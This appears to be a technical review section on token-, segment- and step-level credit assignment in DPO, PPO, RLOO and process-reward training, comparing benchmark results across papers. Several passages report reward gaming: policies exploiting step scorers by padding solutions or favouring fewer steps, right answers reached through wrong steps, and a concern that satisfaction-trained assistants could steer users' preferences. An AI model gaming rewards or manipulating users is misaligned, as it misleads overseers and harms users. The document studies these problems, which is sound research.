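Other examples show DPO rewarding some of the wrong tokens. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, coloured a response in the same way and found that DPO identified some of the good tokens, missed others, and gave high rewards to some bad ones. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, cite earlier work in which the implicit reward put too much weight on punctuation and line breaks.

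Zhao and colleagues also measured how stable these rewards are. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 2,000 pairs and followed 200 examples through 15 checkpoints, ranking tokens by the absolute value of their implicit reward. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The rewards fluctuated more where the reference model was less certain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). A large implicit reward can therefore mean that the token mattered to the annotator, or just that several wordings were possible at that point.

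They conclude that the noise in earlier studies came from measuring models too early in training, before the ranking had gradually settled. Their evidence is that each checkpoint's ranking is closer to the final one than the previous checkpoint's was. But almost any training run would show this pattern, since the final checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself, and the pattern doesn't establish that the final ranking is correct.

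There is better evidence about how well implicit rewards generalise for whole responses than for tokens, but it is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues cite RewardBench, a test of reward models, where DPO models did well at recognising correct reasoning. But Swamy and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward predicted unseen human preferences less accurately than a separate reward model did. Neither result is strong evidence about individual tokens, because a model can rank two responses correctly for a poor reason, such as many small rewards adding up in favour of the longer one.

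### Why preferred responses lose probability

One might expect DPO to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. In practice, the probability of both often falls, and the gap between them widens because the rejected responses fall further. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is

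$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model is zero at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and negative as soon as they differ. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference model. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward has to fall too.

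For example, suppose the preferred responses to a prompt come in two equally common kinds, and the reference model writes each kind half the time. If one kind has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ writes the better kind 73% of the time and the worse kind 27%. The log-probability of the better kind rises by 0.38 and that of the worse kind falls by 0.62, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 0.12.

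The measurements on TL;DR fit this account. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the model before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries declined. Without the fine-tuning, the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero and the average reward showed little trend.

The identity holds for any change to the policy, including one caused by training on random labels, so it can't show whether the fall is harmful. The lost probability may have gone to responses better than anything in the dataset, or to much worse ones. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding that neither a higher implicit reward for preferred responses nor a larger margin reliably leads to a better model.

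A second cause is the effect of shared parameters that Yuan and colleagues analysed. It is probably strongest when the two responses have similar wording, and it can lower the probabilities of both in a single training step, regardless of where the preferred response came from. Rafailov and colleagues' argument, by contrast, is about averages and would apply even to a policy at the exact optimum.

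Assigning credit to smaller parts of a response wouldn't remove either cause. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' totals, so it doesn't fix the level of either total, even if each token has its own weight. Adding a separate term to the loss addresses this more directly. When Li and colleagues trained on sentence-level scores, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose quickly, but they had also added a small imitation loss, which by itself pushes up the probability of those responses.

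### Why training concentrates on the opening

*Shallow Preference Signals* found that a DPO model differs from its reference model mostly in the first tokens of a response. The response-level objective can produce the same pattern at its exact optimum, so crude credit assignment isn't necessarily the cause.

Suppose a model should refuse a request, and the first few words of its response settle whether it does. Refusals score 1 and all other responses score 0. If the reference model refuses 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy refuses more than 99.9% of the time. The change is entirely in the opening words. By the token-level derivation of DPO, the optimal policy changes a token's probability only if the token affects the expected result. Once a response has begun as a refusal, every continuation scores 1, so the optimal policy is identical to the reference model from there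 on. PPO with a perfect value network has the same optimum, so better credit assignment wouldn't spread the change over the rest of the response.

If a response can begin badly and still recover, the optimal policy would also make recoveries more likely. But DPO can learn this only from pairs that contain recoveries, which are rare if nearly all the safe responses in a dataset refuse from the first word.

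Xiao and colleagues tested how much of the useful signal comes early in a response. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then runs ordinary DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.9% to 24.7%. When they kept only the first quarter of each shortened response, the win rate was 23.5%, about one point lower.

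The effect was larger on safety data, where the preferred response was the safer one. A classifier judged 45.2% of the Mistral model's responses to harmful requests safe after DPO and 82.1% after DPO with POET. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share rose from 78.3% to 87.3%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger effect to refusals and compliant responses differing early on. But their method also removes every difference in length between the two responses, which could account for part of the gain.

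### How much comes from length alone

A method that reweights tokens may beat DPO by reducing the influence of response length, without finding the tokens that matter. Xiao and colleagues compared POET with two methods that help test this possibility. SamPO computes the implicit reward from a random subset of tokens, which also evens out the response lengths. D²PO gives each token a weight that shrinks with its position and falls below 0.02 after 200 tokens.

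| Method | Added to DPO | Added to SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| SamPO, random tokens | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| D²PO, early tokens weighted more | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| POET, equal lengths | 24.7 | 24.2 |

The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for the Mistral model. Picking tokens at random gained 9.5 points over DPO, about four fifths of POET's gain, even though it used no information about which tokens were important. It did not improve SimPO, which already averages over tokens and so has less of a length problem to correct. POET still improved SimPO by 4.2 points, perhaps because it concentrates on the opening of the response. However, D²PO also concentrates on the opening, and it made SimPO worse.

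POET's gains over DPO were much smaller for models that had already been trained extensively, at 4.5 points for Llama 3 Instruct and 1.3 for Gemma 2. These two models' win rates without length control fell by 5.1 and 3.9 points.

A gain over plain DPO is therefore weak evidence for better credit assignment, unless the comparison also includes a method that only corrects for length.

### Se-DPO: weights from the model's own rewards

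Zhao and colleagues multiply each token's implicit reward by a weight $c_t$ before adding up the response. For a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$, the margin in the loss becomes

$$m = \sum_t c^w_t\, \hat r^w_t - \sum_t c^l_t\, \hat r^l_t.$$

If every weight is 1, this is DPO. To choose better weights, the paper treats each implicit reward as a true token reward plus noise, and finds the weights that minimize the noise while keeping the total signal constant. If the noise is independent between tokens, the best weight is proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. A token with a reward of 0.4 and a noise variance of 1 would get the same weight as a token with a reward of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.25.

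Neither quantity is known, so Se-DPO uses the current implicit reward in place of the true one and the reference model's uncertainty in place of the variance. A neural network with 16 hidden units turns these two numbers into a weight, and Se-DPO rescales the weights to average 1 within each response. It uses ordinary DPO for about the first 4% of training, then trains the network and the policy together on the same loss. This adds about 7% to the training time.

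Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own responses, ranked by one of two reward models, PairRM or ArmoRM. They compared Se-DPO with DPO and with TGDPO, an earlier method that takes token weights from a separately trained model. A fourth method, Static-Credit, computes Se-DPO's weights only once, at the end of the warm-up.

| Ranking model | Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
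|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Static-Credit | 42.3 | 31.2 | 8.0 |
| PairRM | TGDPO | 43.9 | 34.3 | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | Static-Credit | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| ArmoRM | TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

The paper's headline gains over DPO come from different settings, 9.8 points on AlpacaEval with ArmoRM and 12.2 on Arena-Hard with PairRM. With ArmoRM, Se-DPO's AlpacaEval answers were also 21% longer than DPO's. Length probably doesn't explain the gain, because the length-controlled win rate rose nearly as much, from 38.2% to 47.4%.

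On MT-Bench, however, the model's score fell from 7.9 before any preference training to 6.9 after Se-DPO with ArmoRM. The benchmark has 80 two-part questions, and a judge grades the answers out of 10. With PairRM, Se-DPO scored above 9 in categories such as writing and role-play, but only 3.9 in mathematics, 4.5 in reasoning and 4.6 in coding. If the new weights marked the tokens that make an answer good, they should help most in mathematics, where a single token can ruin an answer. The model seems instead to have specialised in open-ended writing.

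The network's training may encourage this, because the network can lower the loss by giving more weight to the kinds of token that already separate preferred responses from rejected ones, even if those tokens had nothing to do with the ranking.

Zhao and colleagues take Static-Credit's small gains as evidence that the weights must change during training. But Static-Credit freezes its weights after 4% of training, when the implicit rewards have barely formed. Fixed weights from a fully trained DPO model would have been a better test of whether the weights need to change. Tuning could also matter, since the DPO settings came from an earlier paper.

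### 2D-DPO: new labels for every sentence

Se-DPO relies on a guess about which tokens matter. Li and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Their method, 2D-DPO, pairs the best sentences of the preferred response with an equal number of the worst sentences of the rejected one. It then applies a DPO loss to each pair, using the scores to weight the sentences' log-ratios.

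| Model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | None | 30.7 | 25.1 | 7.31 |
| Qwen2 7B | DPO | 29.1 | 29.4 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2D-DPO, helpfulness only | 31.1 | 29.8 | 7.31 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2D-DPO | 31.5 | 30.3 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.1 | 25.4 | 7.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 31.7 | 25.9 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2D-DPO, helpfulness only | 31.8 | 26.7 | 7.34 |
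| Llama 3 8B | 2D-DPO | 32.1 | 27.0 | 7.44 |

On Arena-Hard, 2D-DPO beat DPO by about one point with both models, but the confidence intervals extend about two points in each direction. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit, because 2D-DPO was trained on thousands of GPT-4o judgements that DPO didn't use.

All this extra information helped surprisingly little. One reason may be that 2D-DPO pairs sentences that follow different text, such as the third sentence of one response and the fifth of another. The values of their starting points don't cancel as they do for two responses to the same prompt, so some of the loss reflects how well each response was going before the sentence began.

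### Paying the same reward token by token

A cleaner test would keep the total reward of a response fixed and change only its timing. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO and freezes it. It then trains a fresh copy of the starting model with PPO, giving each token the implicit reward that the frozen DPO model assigns to it. The usual KL penalty applies, and a small reward model adds a score for the whole response at the end.

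They trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and varied when the reward arrived:

| Method | When the reward arrives | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary reward, at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | RTO's reward, all at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | RTO's reward, after each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
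| RTO | RTO's reward, at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | At each token, with DPO's part cancelled at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

DDPO, Semi-RTO and RTO assign the same total reward to a given response. Giving that reward token by token instead of at the end raised scores by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. This gain is the best evidence among these experiments that finer-grained credit helps on preference data, because neither extra labels nor a different total can explain it.

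RS-PPO gives the same DPO token rewards as RTO but subtracts their sum at the last token, so the total reward is just the small reward model's score. It did about as well as RTO. The benefit therefore came from giving rewards earlier, and the sum of DPO's rewards over the whole response hardly mattered. RS-PPO is harder to compare with ordinary PPO, because ordinary PPO used a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters.

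The reason this works also limits what it implies for RLOO. In RS-PPO, if the final score is $R$ and one sets the KL penalty aside, the reward still to come from token $t$ onwards is

$$R - \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_{<t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{<t} \mid x)},$$

where $\beta_1$ sets the size of DPO's token rewards. The second term depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline. In effect, the frozen DPO model gives PPO a ready-made estimate of how well a response is going, which PPO's value network would otherwise have to learn from scratch. That may be why RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. RLOO adds up all the rewards in a response before it computes an advantage, so the same rearrangement would leave its update exactly as it was.

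Zhong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for token rewards. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and a response has $H$ tokens. They prove that finding the best response can take $A^H$ attempts with whole-response rewards, but only $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ with token rewards if a strong model writes the best response with probability at least $A^{-\xi}$. For a two-token vocabulary, three-token responses and $\xi = 1$, that means 8 attempts with whole-response rewards and 4 with token rewards. The proof uses the strong model's log-probabilities as token rewards, so the learner gets new information at every token. It doesn't cover inferring token rewards from preferences between whole responses, as RTO has to do.

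RTO's lead over other methods depends on the benchmark. SimPO, which treats all tokens in a response equally and needs no reinforcement learning, scored 25.5 on AlpacaEval, 1.5 points below RTO, and 14.5 on Arena-Hard, nearly 6 points below RTO.

### Rewards for short segments

A token is often only a fragment of a word, so it is an awkward unit to reward. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide responses into segments of up to about twenty tokens. A new segment starts wherever the fine-tuned model is very uncertain about the next token, since the middle of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning. Using only preferences between whole responses, they train a reward model to score each segment so that the average segment score predicts which response people preferred. They then split each segment's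 reward equally among its tokens for PPO.

| Model | Benchmark | Whole response | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | AlpacaEval | 27.1 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| Phi-3 mini | Arena-Hard | 31.3 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Phi-3.1 mini | AlpacaEval | 19.4 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Phi-3.1 mini | Arena-Hard | 19.5 | 23.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | 21.2 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

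The AlpacaEval results are length-controlled. Segment rewards scored highest in every row, and token rewards beat whole-response rewards in all but one. Yin and colleagues tried sentence rewards only with Phi-3 mini. Those rewards produced the longest answers and a length-controlled win rate of 25.6%, below the whole-response baseline, so finer rewards don't always help.

The gain also depends heavily on how the rewards are scaled. Yin and colleagues subtract the typical reward for a segment's position in the response and divide by the typical spread. Without this step, the segment method scored 19.6% on AlpacaEval with Phi-3 mini, below the 27.1% for whole-response rewards. Two simpler scaling methods scored at most 20.3%.

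A likely reason is that the reward model learns from the average of the segment rewards, but PPO maximises their sum. If segment rewards are usually positive, a response can get a higher total by having more segments. Subtracting the typical reward removes this incentive, because an average extra segment then adds nothing to the total. The answers were longer without the scaling, which is consistent with this explanation.

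This also makes it hard to isolate the effect of reward timing. When Yin and colleagues used the same segment reward model but gave the average score at the end of the response, the AlpacaEval win rate was 27.2%, about the same as with an ordinary reward model and below the segment method's 31.1%. The drop suggests that early rewards help, but the total reward also changed, because the segment method gives a sum of rescaled scores instead of an average.

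### A test with RLOO

All the reinforcement-learning results so far used PPO, but *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* tests token-level rewards with RLOO as well as PPO. Its method, RED, scores every partial response with an ordinary reward model and rewards each token by the change in score it causes. These changes add up to the score of the finished response minus the score of the prompt alone.

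The prompt's score is the same for every response in a group, so it cancels when RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses. RED therefore changes nothing if RLOO treats the whole response as one action. RED can have an effect only if RLOO weights each token by the rewards that come after it, which would make RLOO a token-level method.

In tests with the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On the question-answering dataset Nectar, RED raised PPO's win rate from 33.5% to 59.5% and RLOO's from 36.0% to 42.0%. On TL;DR, PPO's rose from 56.5% to 65.5% and RLOO's from 51.5% to 52.0%. All these figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons for each. With so few, even RLOO's 6-point gain on Nectar could easily be chance.

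The improvement for PPO is much too large for that, and 20 human participants also preferred RED's answers on Nectar to those of ordinary PPO. However, RED moved the policy further from the reference model, so it may have won partly by optimising the reward more aggressively. The advantage mostly disappeared with Llama 3 8B. On Nectar, wins rose by 6.5 points and losses by 6, and on TL;DR the win rate fell by half a point.

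The last experiment used RLOO with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. RED raised the average helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but it raised the harm score more, from 0.85 to 2.05. The training reward, which was half the difference between the two scores, therefore fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

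## Experiments on multi-step mathematical reasoning

The summaries and chat replies in the preference experiments were often only a few dozen tokens long. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, according to Zhang. If one score trains all of those tokens, the weight on most of them depends on what happened elsewhere in the solution. Mathematics is therefore a harder test of the bandit view than chat. It is also a cleaner test, because a program can check the final answer without a reward model or GPT-4 judge.

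A second problem with reasoning is that a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and training on the answer alone then reinforces those steps. Unlike noise, this problem doesn't go away with more samples, because the wrong steps did lead to the reward.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured two kinds of error, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The final-answer error rate is the share of test problems that a model gets wrong. For the trace error rate, human annotators checked 200 solutions with the right answer from each model. The rate is the share of these solutions in which they found at least one wrong step.

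One of these problems asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, which is the right answer.

In the most outcome-based training, the researchers had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. This treats the response as one action, since every token in a kept solution counts equally. The main alternative was to train the model to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or using a reward model.

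| What the model learned from | How they picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then its own right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Its own right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own solutions, ranked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
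| Human solutions, then its own, ranked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then its own, with a process reward model picking each step | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have almost the same final-answer error but very different trace errors. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is enough for correct answers and needs far fewer labels, but that correct reasoning requires feedback on the process or something that imitates it. The comparison doesn't isolate credit assignment, though, because only the second model had learned from human solutions. When they added outcome training to that model, its trace error rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is well within the noise. The annotators also disagreed a lot. The 19.8% trace error would be 7.9% if only errors marked by both annotators counted, and 31.7%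 if one annotator were enough.

The results with reward models are more informative about the one-action view. The outcome reward model predicts after every step whether the solution will end in the right answer, so it estimates the value of each partial solution. The process reward model, trained on human labels for 1,560 solutions, predicts whether all steps so far are correct. The outcome model's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer.

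Ranking solutions with this model cut the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though training still accepted or rejected each solution as a whole. The improvement came from scoring whole responses more accurately, without dividing the credit more finely. Choosing among 96 candidates at each step, using the process reward model to score them, did no better than ranking whole solutions. The process reward model had few labels to learn from, so this isn't strong evidence against step-level training. Still, the results show that a method can keep the bandit view and learn much better reasoning.

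Trace errors matter for oversight because a developer can automatically discard solutions with wrong answers, but someone has to read a solution to find a wrong step behind a right answer. Uesato and colleagues worry more about cases where the outcome is a user's rating. An assistant trained on overall satisfaction could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, whereas feedback on each action alone wouldn't reward it for the later change in their preferences. They expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more in such settings than in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They also warn that the written steps may not reflect the computation inside the network, so a low trace error doesn't guarantee that the model reached its answer by those steps.

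### Sampling the value of every partial solution

Kazemnejad and colleagues designed VinePPO to isolate the effect of better credit assignment. It changes PPO only by replacing the value network with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy completes the solution nine times, and the fraction of correct answers is the estimated value. The change in this estimate over a step is the advantage for every token in that step.

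The experiments used RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. All methods started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on 64 responses per problem, in eight rounds of eight. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Method | RhoMath, MATH | RhoMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K |
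|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.5 | 40.3 | 32.8 | 69.6 |
| RestEM | 17.3 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 72.0 |
| RLOO | 17.3 | 44.5 | 36.8 | 75.3 |
| GRPO | 17.8 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 74.8 |
| DPO+ | 19.2 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 74.4 |
| PPO | 18.1 | 50.1 | 42.8 | 78.9 |
| VinePPO | 23.0 | 53.4 | 46.0 | 80.1 |

RestEM trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, much like the outcome training at DeepMind. DPO+ is a variant of DPO that works better on reasoning. RestEM, DPO+, RLOO and GRPO all treat every token in a response alike, and they scored within four points of one another in every column. VinePPO beat RLOO by 5 to 9 points. This comparison used the same automatic reward throughout, unlike the comparisons on chat, so the gap can't be explained by a judge's taste or a flawed reward model.

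But training on the same number of responses takes more computation with VinePPO. For a solution with ten steps of 50 tokens, it generates about 25,000 extra tokens to evaluate the solution's 500. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as PPO's with RhoMath and twice as long with DeepSeekMath. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a third of the time with RhoMath, because it needed 9 times fewer updates, and in two thirds of the time with DeepSeekMath, where it needed 2.8 times fewer. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found it faster than RLOO and GRPO on the same hardware. But RLOO could have used the extra computation for larger groups, and the comparison, with eight responses per problem, doesn't show how much that would have helped.

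The number of tokens generated for evaluation grows quickly with solution length, because a longer solution has more steps to evaluate and more text to write from each. For a 20,000-token solution with steps of 100 tokens, nine continuations per step come to about 18 million tokens. A trainer could evaluate fewer points, as in SPO, a method Zhang describes that estimates values only at the boundaries of longer segments.

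### Where the gain comes from

Nine continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's value, with a standard error of 0.17 if the true chance of success is 0.5. Yet even with a single continuation per step, which can only estimate the value as 0 or 1, RhoMath scored 19.9% on MATH, compared with 18.1% when trained with PPO. With three continuations, it scored 21.2%.

Comparing VinePPO's noise with RLOO's makes the reason clearer. A step that doesn't change a solution's 50% chance of success should have a weight of zero. In RLOO with eight responses, the weight has a variance of about 0.29, and in VinePPO with nine continuations, about 0.06. With one continuation, VinePPO's variance is 0.5, which is worse than RLOO's. But once a solution is certain to succeed or fail, all continuations have the same outcome and VinePPO's noise vanishes. RLOO still gives the remaining tokens a weight of about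 +½ or −½, although they can no longer affect the result.

Most partial solutions seem to lead almost always to a right answer or almost always to a wrong one. Kazemnejad and colleagues computed accurate values for DeepSeekMath on MATH from 256 continuations each, and found that VinePPO's estimates, which used nine samples, were within 0.05 of them 70–90% of the time. An estimate from nine samples can't be that close to a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. So most of the true values must have been close to 0 or 1.

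Zhang cautions that small numerical differences can add noise to such estimates, because feeding a partial solution back to the model as text doesn't restore exactly the state it was in while writing. Zhang recommends measuring this noise by repeating continuations that should be identical.

### What PPO's value network had learned

The same measurements showed a weakness in PPO's value network. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps after the same partial solution and checked whether the network rated the best one highest. Random guessing would pick the best step 20% of the time, and the network did little better for most of training. VinePPO's sampled estimates usually identified the best step, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect. The network also became less accurate further into a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues think it had memorised openings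 that resembled its training data and couldn't generalise to the more varied text that followed.

By a standard measure, though, the value network was well trained, as its predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in results. A network can do this by telling easy problems from hard ones, and promising solutions from hopeless ones, without being able to rank five continuations of the same text. RLOO's baseline already captures the difficulty of each problem, so a value network that can't rank next steps adds little credit assignment. This helps explain why developers can drop it without losing much.

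In these experiments, however, RLOO did worse without a value network than PPO did with one. The gap was 6.0 points with DeepSeekMath on MATH and 5.6 with RhoMath on GSM8K, but only 0.8 with RhoMath on MATH. The value network may have helped by tracking how well a solution was going, which removes some of the noise even when the network ranks next steps poorly. Tuning may also have contributed, because Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings, then started RLOO and GRPO from those settings and made some further adjustments for stability.

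A later study, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025), trained the same model with each algorithm on the Countdown Game, a number puzzle, and tested it on general reasoning benchmarks. DAPO, which has no value network and gives every token in a response the same advantage, did best overall once Lian had switched off the part that discards groups with identical rewards. The puzzle may depend less on long chains of steps than competition mathematics does, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but PPO's lead over the one-action methods isn't universal.

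### Preference pairs that start at the mistake

DPO can localise credit without a value estimate if the two responses are identical up to the mistake. *Step-DPO* (2024) also removes everything after that step, so the loss compares only one correct and one incorrect next step. For the shirts problem, it would compare a discount of $6 with one of $0.60 and leave out the subtraction that follows.

The dataset has about 10,000 such pairs. The paper also reports that correct steps generated by the model worked better than ones written by people or GPT-4, which the model would have been unlikely to produce. This fits the earlier account of DPO, in which improbable tokens receive the largest changes.

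*GPO* (2025) analyses what this kind of training converges to. If the preferred step is the one with the higher advantage under the reference model, the optimal policy is the one that imitates the reference model's steps with weights of

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x, y_{<i};\, y_i)}{\beta}\Big).$$

At $\beta = 1$, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.4 gets 2.2 times the weight of one that lowers it by 0.4. These weights are calculated as if the reference model will write the rest of the solution. Whole-response DPO, at its optimum, scores each step as if the improved policy will write the rest, which is why it put most of the blame on the last line of the shirts problem when $\beta$ was 0.1. Step-level pairs keep the blame on the step with the original mistake at any $\beta$.

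The same paper tested a version of DPO that concentrates on critical steps. It scored higher than plain DPO on all seven reported measures, by 1 to 7 points. The two largest gains were both from 20.0% to 26.7%, or one more problem in every fifteen.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO relies heavily on people or GPT-4 to find mistakes and ignores every step except the first wrong one. *Full-Step-DPO* instead trains a process reward model on the language model's own solutions and uses its scores to weight every step. *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids having to search for errors by generating rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step.

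Automatic labelling uses sampling instead of human work. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labelled steps for its Step-DPO baseline by sampling at least eight completions from each step and checking their answers. For 3,600 solutions with, say, ten steps each, this requires at least 288,000 completions, while ordinary DPO needs only the solutions' final answers.

Sampled labels also measure whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step, while a human reader would judge whether the step is valid. The sentence about two days in a day would probably pass, because the model went on to multiply by the right number. VinePPO would likewise give it an advantage near zero. Better credit assignment of this kind can raise accuracy, but it doesn't remove the trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured, because those errors don't lower the reward.

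### Step rewards from final answers

A reward model trained only on final answers can score individual tokens if it has the form of DPO's implicit reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model so that its log-ratio for a whole solution predicts whether the answer is right. Each token's implicit reward, $\hat r_t$, is then its score.

The training data consisted of 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. Adding step-level labels brought no further improvement, which agrees with the theory that outcomes can contain nearly as much information as step labels. However, the experiment tested whether the scores helped to pick the best of several finished solutions to MATH problems, which a model can do well without identifying where the bad ones went wrong.

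The paper also found that, of the training objectives it compared, only the one that produced the worst scorer improved the model's own solutions. This is a reason for caution about DPO, which uses the same network to score responses and to generate them.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, put such a scorer into reinforcement learning, in a method called PRIME. The policy writes four solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. PRIME updates the scorer on these results, so that it keeps up with the policy, and then computes an advantage for each token. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes it, this advantage combines the answer with the token rewards through leave-one-out baselines. Without discounting, it is

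$$A_{i,t} = \Big(r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\Big) + \sum_{s \geq t} \big(\hat r_{i,s} - b_i\big),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b_i$ is the average token reward in the other solutions. The first bracket is exactly RLOO's advantage and is the same for every token. The second part differs from token to token.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved the average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the fine-tuned model. Most of that gain comes from reinforcement learning itself. Compared with using outcome rewards alone, which is the relevant comparison for credit assignment, PRIME performed 6.9% better and was 2.5 times as sample-efficient.

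The resulting model also beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with about a tenth as much fine-tuning data (230,000 examples compared with 2.5 million). The two training pipelines differ in many ways, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of token rewards.

PRIME needs no step labels, and it requires far less sampling than VinePPO because it needs no extra continuations. But it trains a second language model alongside the policy, so it loses much of the simplicity that made RLOO attractive. The token rewards also change the total reward that the policy maximises, not just its timing. If the scorer consistently overrates some kind of text, the policy can get more reward by writing more of it, at least until the next updates correct the scorer.

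### Exploiting the step scorer

This risk is greatest when a method adds up the scores of many steps. Suppose a process reward model gives the three steps of the failed shirts solution scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, for a sum of 1.6. Adding five harmless lines that each score 0.9 would raise the sum to 6.1 without fixing the discount.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes PURE, which replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score in the solution, here 0.1, and later steps contribute nothing, so padding the solution doesn't increase the reward. PURE uses an RLOO baseline and can add a second reward from checking the answer.

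*Logs of PURE*, the developers' published training records, reports that computing the baseline per step favoured solutions with fewer steps, and that the model learned to exploit this. Summing positive scores favours solutions with more steps. In both cases, the model was responding to how the trainer combined the scores, not to the quality of the reasoning.

Such comparisons can be noisy. With 8,000 training problems, the average score on five benchmarks was 48.3 when the trainer checked answers for 80 of the problems, 53.3 for 800 and 50.9 for all 8,000. Checking more answers shouldn't make the model worse, and most of the drop from 53.3 to 50.9 came from one benchmark, AMC.

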